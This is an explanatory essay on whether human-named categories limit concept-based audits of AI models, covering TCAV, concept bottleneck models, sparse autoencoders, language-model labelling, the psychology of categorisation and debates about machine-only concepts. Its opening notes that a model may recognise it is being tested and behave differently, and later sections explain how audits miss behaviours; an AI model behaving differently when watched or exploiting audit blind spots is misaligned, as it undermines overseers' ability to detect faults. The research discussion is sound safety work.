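# Whether human categories limit what concept-based audits of AI models can reveal

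## What concept-based audits do and where human categories enter them

In a concept-based audit, auditors check an AI model for unwanted behaviour by studying its internal computations and reporting them as concepts that people can understand, such as "deception" or "user is a beginner". Auditors use this method alongside behavioural tests because a model can pass those tests for the wrong reasons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives several such reasons: the test items may have leaked into the training data, the model may have learned a shortcut that works only on the test, or it may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

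Reports from such audits consist of words, which may limit what they can contain. Suppose a company's customer-service model gives wrong refund advice on 300 of every 100,000 messages. Some of the 300 contain two dates and a misspelt surname. Others switch from the past tense to the present near the end, or quote a price in a sentence without a verb. People who compare the messages see nothing in common, and no language has a word for the set. Yet the model performs a similar computation on all of them, and that computation leads to the wrong advice. An auditor could search the model's internals for deception, hostility, bias against the elderly and a thousand other named concepts, find none of them active, and report no problems.

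The case is invented, but it helps define some terms. A category is a set of things that a person or system treats as alike for some purpose, whether or not the set has a name. A concept is the mental or computational representation that a person or model uses to sort things into a category. The 300 messages form a category only for the model, so the representation behind them would be a machine-only concept.

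### Activations and features

A language model splits text into small pieces, each a word or part of a word, and passes every piece through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for the piece, called an activation. Each number is the output of one artificial neuron, but trying to interpret the numbers one at a time mostly fails. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

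Their main explanation is a hypothesis called superposition. Under this hypothesis, a model represents more properties than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each property. These combinations interfere little with each other because only a few of the properties occur in any one input. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns in the whole list of numbers that respond to some property of the input.

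A calculation in the same study suggests how odd groupings like the refund messages could arise. It involves a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common properties, A, B, C and D. Exactly one property is present at a time, and each calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly on A and guesses among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Lower loss is better, so training favours the neuron that combines A and B, even when they are unrelated. Bricken and colleagues treat such a neuron as a mixture of separate features and try to separate them. To an auditor, the same neuron might look like a machine-only concept, and a list of the inputs that make it fire would not show whether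 it was such a concept or a mixture.

### Four families of method

The most direct way to look for a concept is to choose it beforehand. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced a procedure of this kind, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The analyst collects inputs that show the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random photographs. In some experiments, 30 images were enough. The analyst then runs both sets through the network and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at a chosen layer. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, and moving an activation in that direction makes it more "striped".

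The analyst then takes a class, such as zebras, and asks of each zebra photograph *x* whether the network's output for "zebra" would rise if the activation moved a tiny step in the concept direction. With *f*(*x*) for the activation, *h* for the part of the network that turns it into the zebra output, and *v* for the concept direction, the rate of change is

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

and the TCAV score, over the set *X* of all zebra photographs, is

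$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X|}$$

The score is the share of the class's examples whose output rises along the concept direction. If the output rises for 80 out of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.8. Only the sign of the change matters, so a weak influence counts as much as a strong one. Because any random set of images also yields a direction, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with new random images, and accept a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

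Kim and colleagues describe interpretation as a map from the space of a machine's activations to the space of human concepts, and they accept that the map may leave parts of the machine's space unexplained. The refund messages would fall in one of those parts. However, TCAV can test a concept that has no name. An analyst who had already collected the 300 messages could use them as the examples and measure the concept's influence. The hard part is knowing which messages to collect.

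Concept bottleneck models have the list of concepts built into the model itself. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks that predict human-specified concepts from an image and then predict the answer from those concepts alone. They used 10 clinical concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, to grade arthritis in knee x-rays, and 112 attributes, such as wing colour, to tell apart 200 species of bird. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that value and see how the grade changes.

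The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task. On the bird task, an unconstrained network misidentified 17.5% of photographs, against 24.3% for a bottleneck network that learned the attributes first and the species afterwards. A network that learned both together, and so could adjust the attributes to suit the task, had an error of 19.9%. Plausibly, its attributes kept their old names but carried extra information about the species. Researchers call this leakage, and Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, consider it the most fundamental drawback of models trained on named concepts. When a user reads "wing colour: black" off a leaky model, the value behind that label also encodes information other than wing colour.

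Experts no longer have to write the list of concepts. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a language model proposes the concepts and a filter prunes them. The vocabulary is still indirectly human, since the language model learned it from human text.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) leave the words until the end. An SAE is a network that rebuilds activations from a few active features out of a large learned set. It approximates each activation **x** as

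$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where each **d***ᵢ* is the direction of one feature, *fᵢ*(**x**) is how strongly that feature is active on this input, and **b** is a constant. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on the total activity of the features, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons and studied one set of 4,096 features most closely; their largest had 131,072. Human concepts play no part in this training. They come in afterwards, when someone has to say what each feature responds to. According to Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, the usual practice is to show a language model the text fragments that activate a feature most strongly and have it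 write a short label. A common check is to see how well another model can predict the feature's activity from the label alone.

In the remaining family of methods, a language model describes an activation in sentences instead of using a fixed set of features. Activation oracles learn to do this from questions with known answers, so their training covers only what researchers already know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method intended to remove this limitation. Its natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models, one that turns an activation into text and another that turns the text back into the activation. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), part of the appeal is that the outputs of earlier tools have to be interpreted. Sentences also have an advantage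 over labels because they can describe a grouping for which no single word exists. But the auditor has only the text to work from, so the audit misses anything the auditor cannot understand from it.

### The steps of an audit

Real audits combine several of these operations, and human categories shape nearly all of them. Auditors must first decide what counts as unwanted behaviour, and with TCAV or a bottleneck model they must also decide which concepts to test. Barez and colleagues point out that a bottleneck model cannot discover a feature missing from its list of concepts. They consider methods that discover features more useful for safety work, where the failures that matter may be ones nobody has thought of. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, similarly object that any fixed vocabulary may bias the explanation and miss important parts of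 the computation.

The auditor then needs data to run through the model, and the choice of data can change the findings considerably. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) explained the same scene-recognition network twice, using two collections of annotated photographs. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels the second time. One neuron was labeled "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other. For 32 concepts that occur in both collections, the two directions TCAV learned for the same concept were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means identical. Yet each direction picked out its concept reasonably well within its own collection. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences in content are the cause. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of one collection and 0.5% of the other.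 They also observe that researchers choose such collections almost entirely by whether concept labels already exist for them. The inputs used in an audit therefore depend on what people previously chose to annotate.

Audits of language models depend less on annotated data, but people still choose the prompts. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of models with planted behaviours, used 50 generic prompts to collect activations for its SAE tool. Those prompts are unlikely to include a refund message with two dates and a misspelt surname. If the feature behind the model's wrong advice on such a message never activates, no later step can recover it.

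Features that do fire need labels. The labelling model looks for a phrase that covers a feature's strongest examples, but it can only choose from phrases people use. Feldhus and Kopf report that the label also varies with the prompt and the labelling model. Auditors then shorten the list of features, because it is long and much of it looks like noise. The SAE tool in AuditBench, for example, leaves out features that a language model marks as low-level, as well as places in the text where the active features have no common theme. Removing incoherent material is sensible when it is noise, but the feature behind the refund messages would look just as incoherent, because it fires on dates in some places and on verbless prices in others.

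Even a coherent, well-labelled list of concepts can be too long for its reader. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed 125 participants recruited online photographs with explanations made of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and asked them to mark which concepts were present. Participants recognised 71.7% of the concepts in the photograph when the explanation had 8, 61.0% when it had 16 and 56.8% when it had 32. The median time per photograph rose from 17.4 to 46.2 seconds. The study also asked how long an explanation participants would want, given that longer ones account for more of the model's predictions, and 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts while 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation should use at most 32 concepts. Several of the methods they examined use far more, with 112 for the bird model and 660 or 1,197 for others.

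The limit of 32 concepts is approximate. Recognition was already falling between 8 and 16 concepts, individual scores varied widely, and participants guessed the model's answer about equally well with 8 concepts (64.8%) as with 32 (63.6%). Most participants also had little experience with machine learning, and Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that a developer looking for a fault might tolerate more concepts. A language model acting as auditor could presumably read a much longer list, although a person would still have to read its conclusions. In the case of the refund messages, a set without a name can sometimes be described as a combination of named things (two dates and a misspelling, or a change of tense, or a verbless price), but only if the combination is short enough for a reader to tolerate.

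The auditor forms hypotheses from whatever survives and tests them, usually by prompting the model and reading its answers. The auditor can write test messages for a hypothesis such as "the model flatters its users", but has little to go on without a description of the behaviour. The last step is grading. In a benchmark, another language model often compares the auditor's guesses with the researchers' written description of the planted behaviour. This grader can mark a correct guess wrong because the wording is unfamiliar, and such a benchmark would not include a behaviour that the researchers could not describe. Outside benchmarks, the grader is whoever reads the report and decides which findings make enough sense to act on.

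### Three ways to miss the same behaviour

If an audit misses the refund messages, the tool may never have isolated the feature. SAEs have coverage gaps that are hard to predict, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note, and researchers have no sure way to tell when they have found everything. According to an update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series of interpretability research, the features are interpretable, but there is no clear evidence that they are the "true" ones or that the set is complete. Such gaps need not come from human categories. The set of features may be too small, or the training data may contain too few relevant messages.

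The tool may instead isolate the feature, but the auditor gives it the wrong name. The neuron that was named "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with another had at least one wrong name, unless it responds to both. The names that designers choose for concepts in bottleneck models can also be wrong. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) traced the concepts in such models back to the input image and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there. In later work that Sinha and Zhang review, researchers covered the part of a picture that showed a concept, and the model still gave values for that concept.

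Quality checks do not reliably expose such errors. Kumar and Ahuja tested two existing measures of faithfulness (how well an explanation reproduces the model's own outputs) on explanations that were partly or wholly random. One measure gave a perfect score to explanations whose importance weights were random. With one version of the other measure, the reconstructed answer matched the model's top answer 97.6% of the time for a completely random explanation, compared with 9% for a perfect one.

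A label can also be roughly right but too broad or too narrow. Feldhus and Kopf illustrate labelling with a feature whose strongest examples concern childhood memories, an appreciation of science and a rewarding career, and whose label is "Personal experiences or opinions". The label fits all three, but it also fits much of what people write. For the refund messages, "refund requests" would be too broad and "messages with two dates" too narrow. If the company receives 10,000 refund requests in every 100,000 messages, and all 300 bad cases are among them, the model errs on 3% of refund requests. An auditor who follows the broad label and checks 20 random refund requests has a 54% chance of seeing no errors, and would then have some reason to drop the hypothesis.

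These failures have different remedies. A larger SAE, or one trained on more suitable data, may pick up a feature that an earlier one missed. Fresh examples can expose a wrong label, and a better labelling model can replace it. A label that is too broad or too narrow may come from a careless labeller, but if careful labellers keep producing such labels, it is more likely that no short phrase fits the set. Features that an auditor discards as incoherent are harder to diagnose, because they are missing from the report just like features the SAE never found. The SAE did find them, but they were dropped afterwards when nobody could say what they were about.

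## How human categories are structured

An auditor who discards a feature as incoherent relies on a sense of which things belong together. Psychologists have measured that sense since the 1970s, mostly with everyday categories such as furniture, birds and tools. Their experiments show which groupings people see at once, which they can form when they have a reason to, and which they learn only with effort.

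### The basic level

The same object belongs to several categories. A kitchen chair is also a chair and a piece of furniture. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, argued that one level in such a hierarchy, which they called the basic level, has a special status. In this example, "chair" is the basic level, "furniture" is the superordinate level above it, and "kitchen chair" is a subordinate level below it.

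"Basic Objects in Natural Categories" (Rosch et al., 1976) covers nine hierarchies of categories, including tools, clothing, vehicles and birds. In the first experiment, 200 students listed the attributes of objects from their names. Each name was given to 20 students, and the researchers kept the attributes that at least six of them listed. "Furniture" had 3 such attributes. Chairs, tables and lamps had 9.0 on average, and narrower kinds such as kitchen chairs had 10.3. Going from "furniture" to "chair" therefore adds most of the information. Descriptions of how people move when they use an object followed a similar pattern. Tools in general had 2 shared movements, hammers, saws and screwdrivers had 19.2 on average, and narrower kinds had 18.0.

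Lists of attributes depend on words, so Rosch and colleagues also compared shapes. They overlaid outline drawings of objects and measured how much they overlapped. In 15 of 16 comparisons, objects from the same basic-level category overlapped more than objects from different basic-level categories within the same superordinate category. They then averaged pairs of outlines into single drawings. Students gave the right basic-level name for 78% of the averages made from two objects of the same kind, such as two chairs. When the two objects were different kinds of furniture, students identified the average as furniture no better than chance, unless one of the original objects was still recognisable.

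People also identify objects at the basic level first. Students who heard a name and then saw a picture took 535 milliseconds to confirm a basic-level name, 591 for a superordinate name and 659 for a subordinate one. When other students named pictures freely, 1,595 of their 1,618 answers were basic-level names. They used these names even when the set of pictures contained two kinds of chair and the word "chair" did not distinguish between them.

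Names are only part of the explanation, because young children can sort by categories they cannot yet name. Three-year-olds looked at three pictures and chose the two that were the same kind of thing. They were right 99% of the time when the pair matched at the basic level and 55% when it matched only at the superordinate level. Yet they could correctly name only 65% of the basic-level pairs.

### Typicality and uncertain members

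Some members of a category are better examples than others. In studies published in 1973 and 1975, Rosch asked people to rate how well items fitted their idea of a category. They rated a chair, for instance, as a more typical piece of furniture than a bookcase. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, traced such ratings to shared attributes. People judge an item more typical the more attributes it shares with other members of its category and the fewer it shares with members of contrasting categories. In each of six superordinate categories, virtually no attributes were common to all 20 members studied, but the five most typical members shared many.

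Category membership itself can be uncertain. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural Categories*, showed 30 students 540 pairs of an item and a category and asked whether the item belonged to the category, then repeated the task in a second session. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. On moderately typical items, such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often changed their answers between sessions.

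Psychologists disagree about what people store in memory to make these judgements. On the prototype account, people store a summary of the category, such as an average bird, and compare new cases with it. On the exemplar account, which Medin and Schaffer set out in 1978, they remember individual birds and compare new animals with those. Both accounts explain typicality, because a robin resembles both the average bird and many remembered ones. But exemplars preserve combinations of features that an average loses, such as that small birds tend to sing and large ones tend not to. On the theory-based account, which Murphy and Medin defended in 1985, similarity is too weak to explain why things belong to the same category, and people also rely on what they know about causes. For example, onlookers may class a party guest who jumps into a swimming pool fully clothed as drunk, although nobody would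 list jumping into pools as a feature of drunk people. On this account, members of a category can look nothing alike, provided that someone knows what connects them.

### Cue validity and category utility

Rosch and colleagues argued that the middle level is special because attributes come in bundles, and a good category captures such a bundle. For example, creatures with feathers are more likely than creatures with fur to have wings. They measured this with cue validity, the probability that a thing belongs to a category given that it has a certain attribute. Feathers have high cue validity for "bird", while legs have low cue validity. A category's total cue validity is the sum over its attributes. Superordinate categories have low totals because their members share few attributes. Subordinate categories have low totals because their members share most of their attributes with members of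 neighboring categories, as kitchen chairs do with other chairs.

Simply summing probabilities would not give this result. Every bird is an animal, so anything with wings is at least as likely to be an animal as a bird, and no category could have a higher total than a larger one that contains it. Rosch and colleagues recognized this problem and said that their total was not a probability, but reflected how many attributes a category's members share and how few of those attributes belong to other categories.

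Gluck and Corter later proposed category utility, which measures how much better one can guess an item's attributes after learning its category. Hollink, Bilgin and van Ossenbruggen (2020), in *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?*, illustrate it with birds: someone who knows that a thing is a bird can predict that it flies, has wings and lays eggs. For a division into *K* categories, the formula is

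$$CU = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(c_k)\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left[P(v_{ij}\mid c_k)^2 - P(v_{ij})^2\right]$$

where *cₖ* is a category and *vᵢⱼ* is the *j*-th possible value of attribute *i*. The squares come from a simple model of guessing. If a value occurs with probability *P* and a person guesses it equally often, the guess and the value coincide with probability *P*². The bracket is therefore the gain in correct guesses from knowing the category. Dividing by *K* penalises long lists of categories, since otherwise no division could beat putting every item in a category of its own.

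In a simple example, eight animals have three attributes. Four have feathers and wings, and four have fur and no wings. Size is independent of the other two attributes, with two large and two small animals in each set of four. Without any categories, a guesser gets half of the values right. A single group of all eight animals doesn't improve on this, so it scores 0. Two groups, feathered and furred, make covering and wings certain. The gain is 0.5 for each of these attributes and 0 for size, and dividing the total by the two groups gives a score of 0.5. Four groups, which also separate the animals by size, make all three attributes certain and raise the total gain to 1.5, but dividing by four gives a score of only 0.375, so the middle level of two groups scores highest.

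Now suppose that the learner also notices diet and habitat, and that both always go with size. The animals are the same, but the scores change:

| Division of the eight animals | Three attributes | With diet and habitat added |
|---|---|---|
| One group | 0 | 0 |
| Feathered and furred | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Four groups, by covering and size | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Large and small | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Four groups now score higher than the two larger groups they subdivide, so a learner sensitive to finer attributes has reason to prefer finer categories. But the division into large and small scores highest, and it cuts across the original hierarchy. Such a category is more troublesome for an audit than a finer one, because an auditor can describe a finer category by adding an adjective to a familiar noun but may have no noun to start from when a category cuts across familiar ones.

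Rosch and colleagues limited their claims to what a given creature can perceive. They noted that a dog's world must include distinctions of smell that humans cannot make. They claimed that categories form by the same principle in people everywhere, but expected the categories to vary with people's surroundings and knowledge.

Category utility and cue validity usually give similar predictions about which level is basic, according to a comparison by Belohlavek and Trnecka that Hollink and colleagues cite. Both measures depend heavily on which attributes the researcher includes.

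### Experts and the Itza' Maya

One participant in the 1976 experiments had been an airplane mechanic. He listed many attributes for airplanes, while most students listed few, and he pictured them from below, with their engines in view. Rosch and colleagues suggested that experts might have a different basic level and left the question to later research.

Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, tested whether expertise changes how people categorize objects. Each experiment included 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts, all with at least ten years of experience. Every expert answered questions about both kinds of animal, serving as a novice in the other field. In their own field, the experts listed almost as many new attributes for "robin" or "beagle" as for "bird" or "dog". When naming pictures, they used the narrower name 57% of the time in their own field and 21% of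 the time outside it. Within their own fields, bird experts used narrower names far more often than dog experts (74% against 40%), perhaps because birdwatching is mostly about telling species apart, while dog experts mainly train, groom and breed one or two breeds.

The response times showed a similar change. Dog experts took 608 milliseconds to confirm a dog's breed and 630 to confirm that it was a dog. With birds, they took 824 milliseconds to confirm the species and 737 to confirm that it was a bird. This is roughly what category utility would predict for people who have learned more attributes, although the experts were only about as fast at the narrower level as at the basic level. Tanaka and Taylor described the change as easier access to the narrower categories rather than a shift in the basic level, because "dog" is still the most general category whose members have similar shapes,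 even for experts.

If knowledge alone set the preferred level, people who live close to nature should reason with narrower categories than city-dwellers do. The 1976 experiments found that American students treat "tree" and "fish" as basic, while anthropologists found that traditional societies favour the level of "oak" and "trout". Coley, Medin and Atran (1997), in *Does rank have its privilege?*, compared the inferences of American students with those of the Itza' Maya, who farm and hunt in the Guatemalan rainforest. Students rated, for example, how likely it was that all fish have a certain enzyme if all trout have it. The Itza' Maya answered similar questions about diseases in local species.

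Both the students and the Itza' Maya favoured the level of oak and trout. They readily extended a property from one kind of oak to all oaks, but were much less confident about extending it from oaks to all trees. *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought* (Coley, Medin and colleagues, 1996) proposes that people can expect members of a category to share properties without knowing much about them. The students knew little about oaks, but English has a separate word for oaks and describes red oaks as a kind of oak, which may have been enough for them to expect that oaks share hidden properties. The Itza' Maya could have based the same expectation on experience. If this explanation is right, people trust a category partly because it has a name, and readers of an audit report may likewise assume that everything under a one-word label behaves the same way.

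In a related experiment, also in the 1996 chapter, participants were told, for example, that wolves and deer had one disease and wolves and coyotes had another, and judged which disease other mammals were likely to have. Michigan students chose the disease of the more varied pair 96% of the time, presumably because a varied pair represents mammals better. The Itza' Maya, who answered about animals of their own region, did so 35% of the time. They often reasoned about how a disease would spread, and one woman argued that rats and mice live close enough together to infect each other. The kind of knowledge people have seems to matter, which fits the theory-based account. In a version about trees, American tree taxonomists chose the more varied pair 86% of the time, but Chicago park workers who maintain trees chose it only 27% of the time. Culture therefore does not explain the difference between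 the students and the Itza', and the amount of expertise does not explain it either, since the taxonomists and park workers both knew trees well. Medin and Atran, in *The Native Mind*, conclude more generally that typicality and basic-level effects found in the usual study populations are often absent or different elsewhere.

### Categories made for a purpose

Nearly all the categories in these experiments have established names. Barsalou (1983), in *Ad hoc categories*, studied sets that people put together to achieve a goal, such as things to take from one's home during a fire. Children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket all belong to this category but otherwise have little in common. The dog shares more attributes with wild mammals, which are outside the category, than with the stereo.

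Barsalou asked 20 students for the first four examples that came to mind in nine common categories, such as fruit, and nine ad hoc ones, such as ways to escape being killed by the Mafia. The 80 answers per category included an average of 20.3 different items for common categories and 37.0 for ad hoc ones. In a follow-up, students had 15 seconds to write down as many members as they could, and averaged 5.67 for common categories and 4.22 for ad hoc ones. Ad hoc categories are apparently less well established in memory, so people have to search for members instead of recalling them.

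Yet people agreed about equally on typicality in both kinds of category. The average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.50 for common categories and 0.56 for ad hoc ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. But the source of typicality seems to differ. According to the entry on ad hoc categories in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* (OECS), a member of an ad hoc category is typical if it comes close to an ideal, even one that few members reach. For foods to eat on a diet, the ideal is zero calories. When many people pursue the same goal often enough, the category may gain its own word. OECS gives the example of "food", which covers plants, animals and manufactured products that have little in common except that people eat them.

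People can therefore form a category without having a word for it or storing it in memory, if they have a goal that guides what they look for. An auditor with a record of the errors on the refund messages could easily form the category "messages that the model answers wrongly". This category covers all 300, but it does not help anyone predict whether the model will answer the next message wrongly. To predict that, the auditor needs to know what the model responds to.

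### Six ways to divide eight objects

Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961) studied how people learn categories they had no prior reason to form. They used eight objects that varied in three two-valued attributes, such as colour, shape and size, and asked people to learn a division of the objects into two groups of four. The learners guessed each object's group and were then told whether they were right. There are 70 ways to choose four objects out of eight, but only six types if the attributes are treated as interchangeable. The table gives an example of each type and its category utility.

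| Type | One of the two groups | Difficulty | Category utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | All black objects | Easiest | 0.25 |
| II | Black triangles and white squares | Second | 0 |
| III | The black objects except the large square, plus the large white triangle | Middle | 0.125 |
| IV | Objects with at least two of the properties black, triangular and small | Middle | 0.1875 |
| V | The black objects except the large square, plus the large white square | Middle | 0.0625 |
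| VI | Objects with one or all three of the properties black, triangular and small | Hardest | 0 |

Types III, IV and V were about equally hard to learn. Type IV is closest to an everyday category, because its members resemble a small black triangle to varying degrees. If category utility alone determined how easily people learn, type IV would be second easiest and type II would tie for hardest. Half of the objects in a type II group are black and half are triangles, just as in the whole set, so knowing that an object belongs to the group doesn't help predict any single attribute. But people learned type II faster than type IV, probably because they could find a rule that combines two attributes and ignore the third.

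The advantage of type II depends on how people perceive the attributes. Type II lost its advantage when Nosofsky and Palmeri (1996) repeated the task with patches of colour that varied in hue, brightness and saturation, which people find hard to attend to separately.

A programmer could write the rule for Type VI in one line, as a check on whether an object has an odd number of the properties. Human learners get little help from any one attribute, or even two together, and mostly have to memorise all eight objects. How simple a category is thus depends partly on which operations come easily to the learner. A category that people can only learn as a list might be simple for a model. The learners in these experiments were also told after each guess which group the object belonged to. An auditor of the refund model who has no record of the errors gets no such feedback and has to consider many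 more than three attributes.

### Convex regions and Goodman's problem

In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), Gärdenfors represents things as points in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, brightness or size, so that similar things lie close together. He proposes, as a general criterion, that a natural concept is a convex region of this space, meaning that if two points belong to the region, so does every point on the straight line between them. If two shades both count as red, for example, the shades between them should too.

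The convexity criterion fits well with prototypes, because if people assign each item to the nearest prototype by straight-line distance, the resulting regions are always convex. It fits less well with what people can learn. Of the six types, only I and IV divide the objects into groups that two separate convex regions could contain, yet type II was the second easiest to learn. Convexity is therefore better understood as a proposal about which concepts come naturally to people than as a limit on which ones they can learn.

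Goodman had raised a more basic difficulty in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), which is that observations alone never settle which grouping to use. He defined a word, "grue", that applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every green emerald examined before that date is also grue, so the same observations support both the prediction that later emeralds will be green and the prediction that they will be blue. One can construct any number of such words. Even without invented words, eight items can be divided into groups in 4,140 ways, and people seriously consider very few of them.

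Goodman argued that people favour "green" because they have long used it to make predictions. By this standard, a machine-only concept would start at a disadvantage with human readers even if it predicted the model's behaviour well, because nobody has used it before. Gärdenfors argues that green things fill a convex region of colour space, while grue things do not. This works only because the space has hue as a dimension. Someone who built a space from "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (green and blue exchanged) could make grue convex and green irregular. Gärdenfors rules out such spaces by relying on the dimensions of human perception, many of which he considers innate.

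A language model learns its dimensions during training. The refund messages would lie far apart in a space whose dimensions are the number of dates, the tense of the verbs and the spelling of names, but they might fill a single convex region in the model's activation space.

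## Three views on how much human categories hide

The psychology of categories does not rule out a grouping like the refund messages. Researchers disagree about how often real models form such groupings and why an audit would miss them. Some think that models use many concepts people lack, so an audit written in human terms will miss things that better tools alone cannot reveal (the limit view). Others expect capable models to develop roughly the same categories as people, either because both learn from the same world or because the models learn from human text (the convergence view). Still others think that ordinary language can describe any category if the description is long enough, and they blame missed behaviour on tools that could improve (the tool view).

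### The limit view

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, describe the problem using two overlapping sets, M for machine concepts and H for human concepts. The overlap contains the concepts that people and machines share, H − M those that only people have, and M − H those that only machines have. An audit that reports in existing human terms can cover the overlap but not M − H. Hewitt and colleagues assume that M − H has members.

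Hewitt and colleagues also distrust the overlap between human and model concepts. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single neuron whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would rather give it a new word, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M, as a reminder that it only partly matches the human concept. Someone who reads "sentiment" in an audit report will probably assume that the neuron handles sarcasm or faint praise as a person would, even though nobody may have checked.

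They call this danger confirmation bias: researchers hope to find human-like concepts in a network and accept a rough match too easily. They suggest the matches are poor by asking why safety teams at leading AI companies still rely on collecting better human feedback if researchers have already found a concept of safety inside the models. This is weak evidence, since a company might have found a good match and still consider feedback cheaper or more reliable.

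Their main example of a concept in M − H comes from the board game go. In the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo surprised expert players with move 37. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo may have recognised a pattern on the board that people had not thought of and still do not understand. But AlphaGo also searched ahead through possible continuations, and a long enough search can produce a surprising move from ordinary concepts. Chess provides firmer evidence, because researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from a chess program and taught them to grandmasters.

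M − H, if it exists, may grow as models become more capable. Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time, conjectured that models become easier to understand as they approach human ability and harder once they pass it. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger summarised the idea in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) after long exchanges with Olah, who called the summary pretty accurate. Very simple models are easy to interpret. Somewhat larger ones are harder because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. Concepts become crisper with more capacity, and Olah had found the image model InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. He expected this to continue up to about human-level performance, after which the concepts would remain crisp but become "quite alien".

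Olah's evidence covers only the improving part of this curve, and the later decline is a guess. Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post a year later, doubted even the improvement. Filan pointed out that researchers did not know how the networks built their seemingly human concepts, and that the images that most strongly activate a neuron can be unrecognisable.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) makes the most developed recent case for the limit view. It argues that researchers keep finding familiar concepts in networks, which could organise information in a vast number of ways, because the search favours such concepts. Many methods, such as TCAV, start from a concept the analyst has chosen, and the others usually count as successful only if people can label the results. Published findings are therefore a poor sample of what models contain, and the scarcity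 of machine-only concepts among them is weak evidence that models have few.

Pierucci and colleagues also distinguish finding a representation from interpreting it. Researchers can locate a pattern, measure when it is active and change the model's behaviour by altering it without knowing what it represents. They can refer to it by coordinates or a serial number. Pierucci and colleagues cite as a precedent a neural network that learned a map of odours. The map preserves the similarities people perceive between smells and predicts how receptors and neurons respond in distantly related animals. Researchers can use it without first naming each of its dimensions.

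They add a counting argument. Any set of internal states is a possible distinction, and a model with *N* possible states has 2ᴺ such sets. In the usual mathematical idealisation, *N* is infinite. There are then uncountably many sets but only countably many finite descriptions, so most sets have no finite description. A real network has finitely many states, so listing a set's states would describe it, but the list might be impossibly long.

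The refund company's 100,000 messages have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ subsets, which is about 1 followed by 30,103 zeros. A vocabulary of 50,000 words yields about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 words, most of them nonsense, so short descriptions can pick out only a tiny fraction of the subsets. But nearly all of those subsets are random collections that would be of no use to a model. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, and count something as a representation only if it tracks a regularity and takes part in the model's computation. Their argument shows that machine-only concepts are possible but leaves open whether training produces any.

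Few people have studied concepts that matter to a model's computation but do not fit human categories. Barez and colleagues call this work "underexplored" in their November 2026 survey.

One can accept all this and still doubt that M − H matters much for audits. It might consist mostly of intermediate calculations that never lead to unwanted behaviour. It is also hard to show that a given concept belongs in M − H. Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for structures that researchers can find repeatedly, that affect the model's behaviour when altered, and whose labels are all weak or unstable. The last condition is a problem because unstable labels may only mean that the labellers are poor or that nobody has yet had the right idea. Pierucci and colleagues themselves distinguish ideas people are unlikely to think of from ideas people could not understand. An audit may miss both, but a clever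 enough explanation would solve the problem for the first kind.

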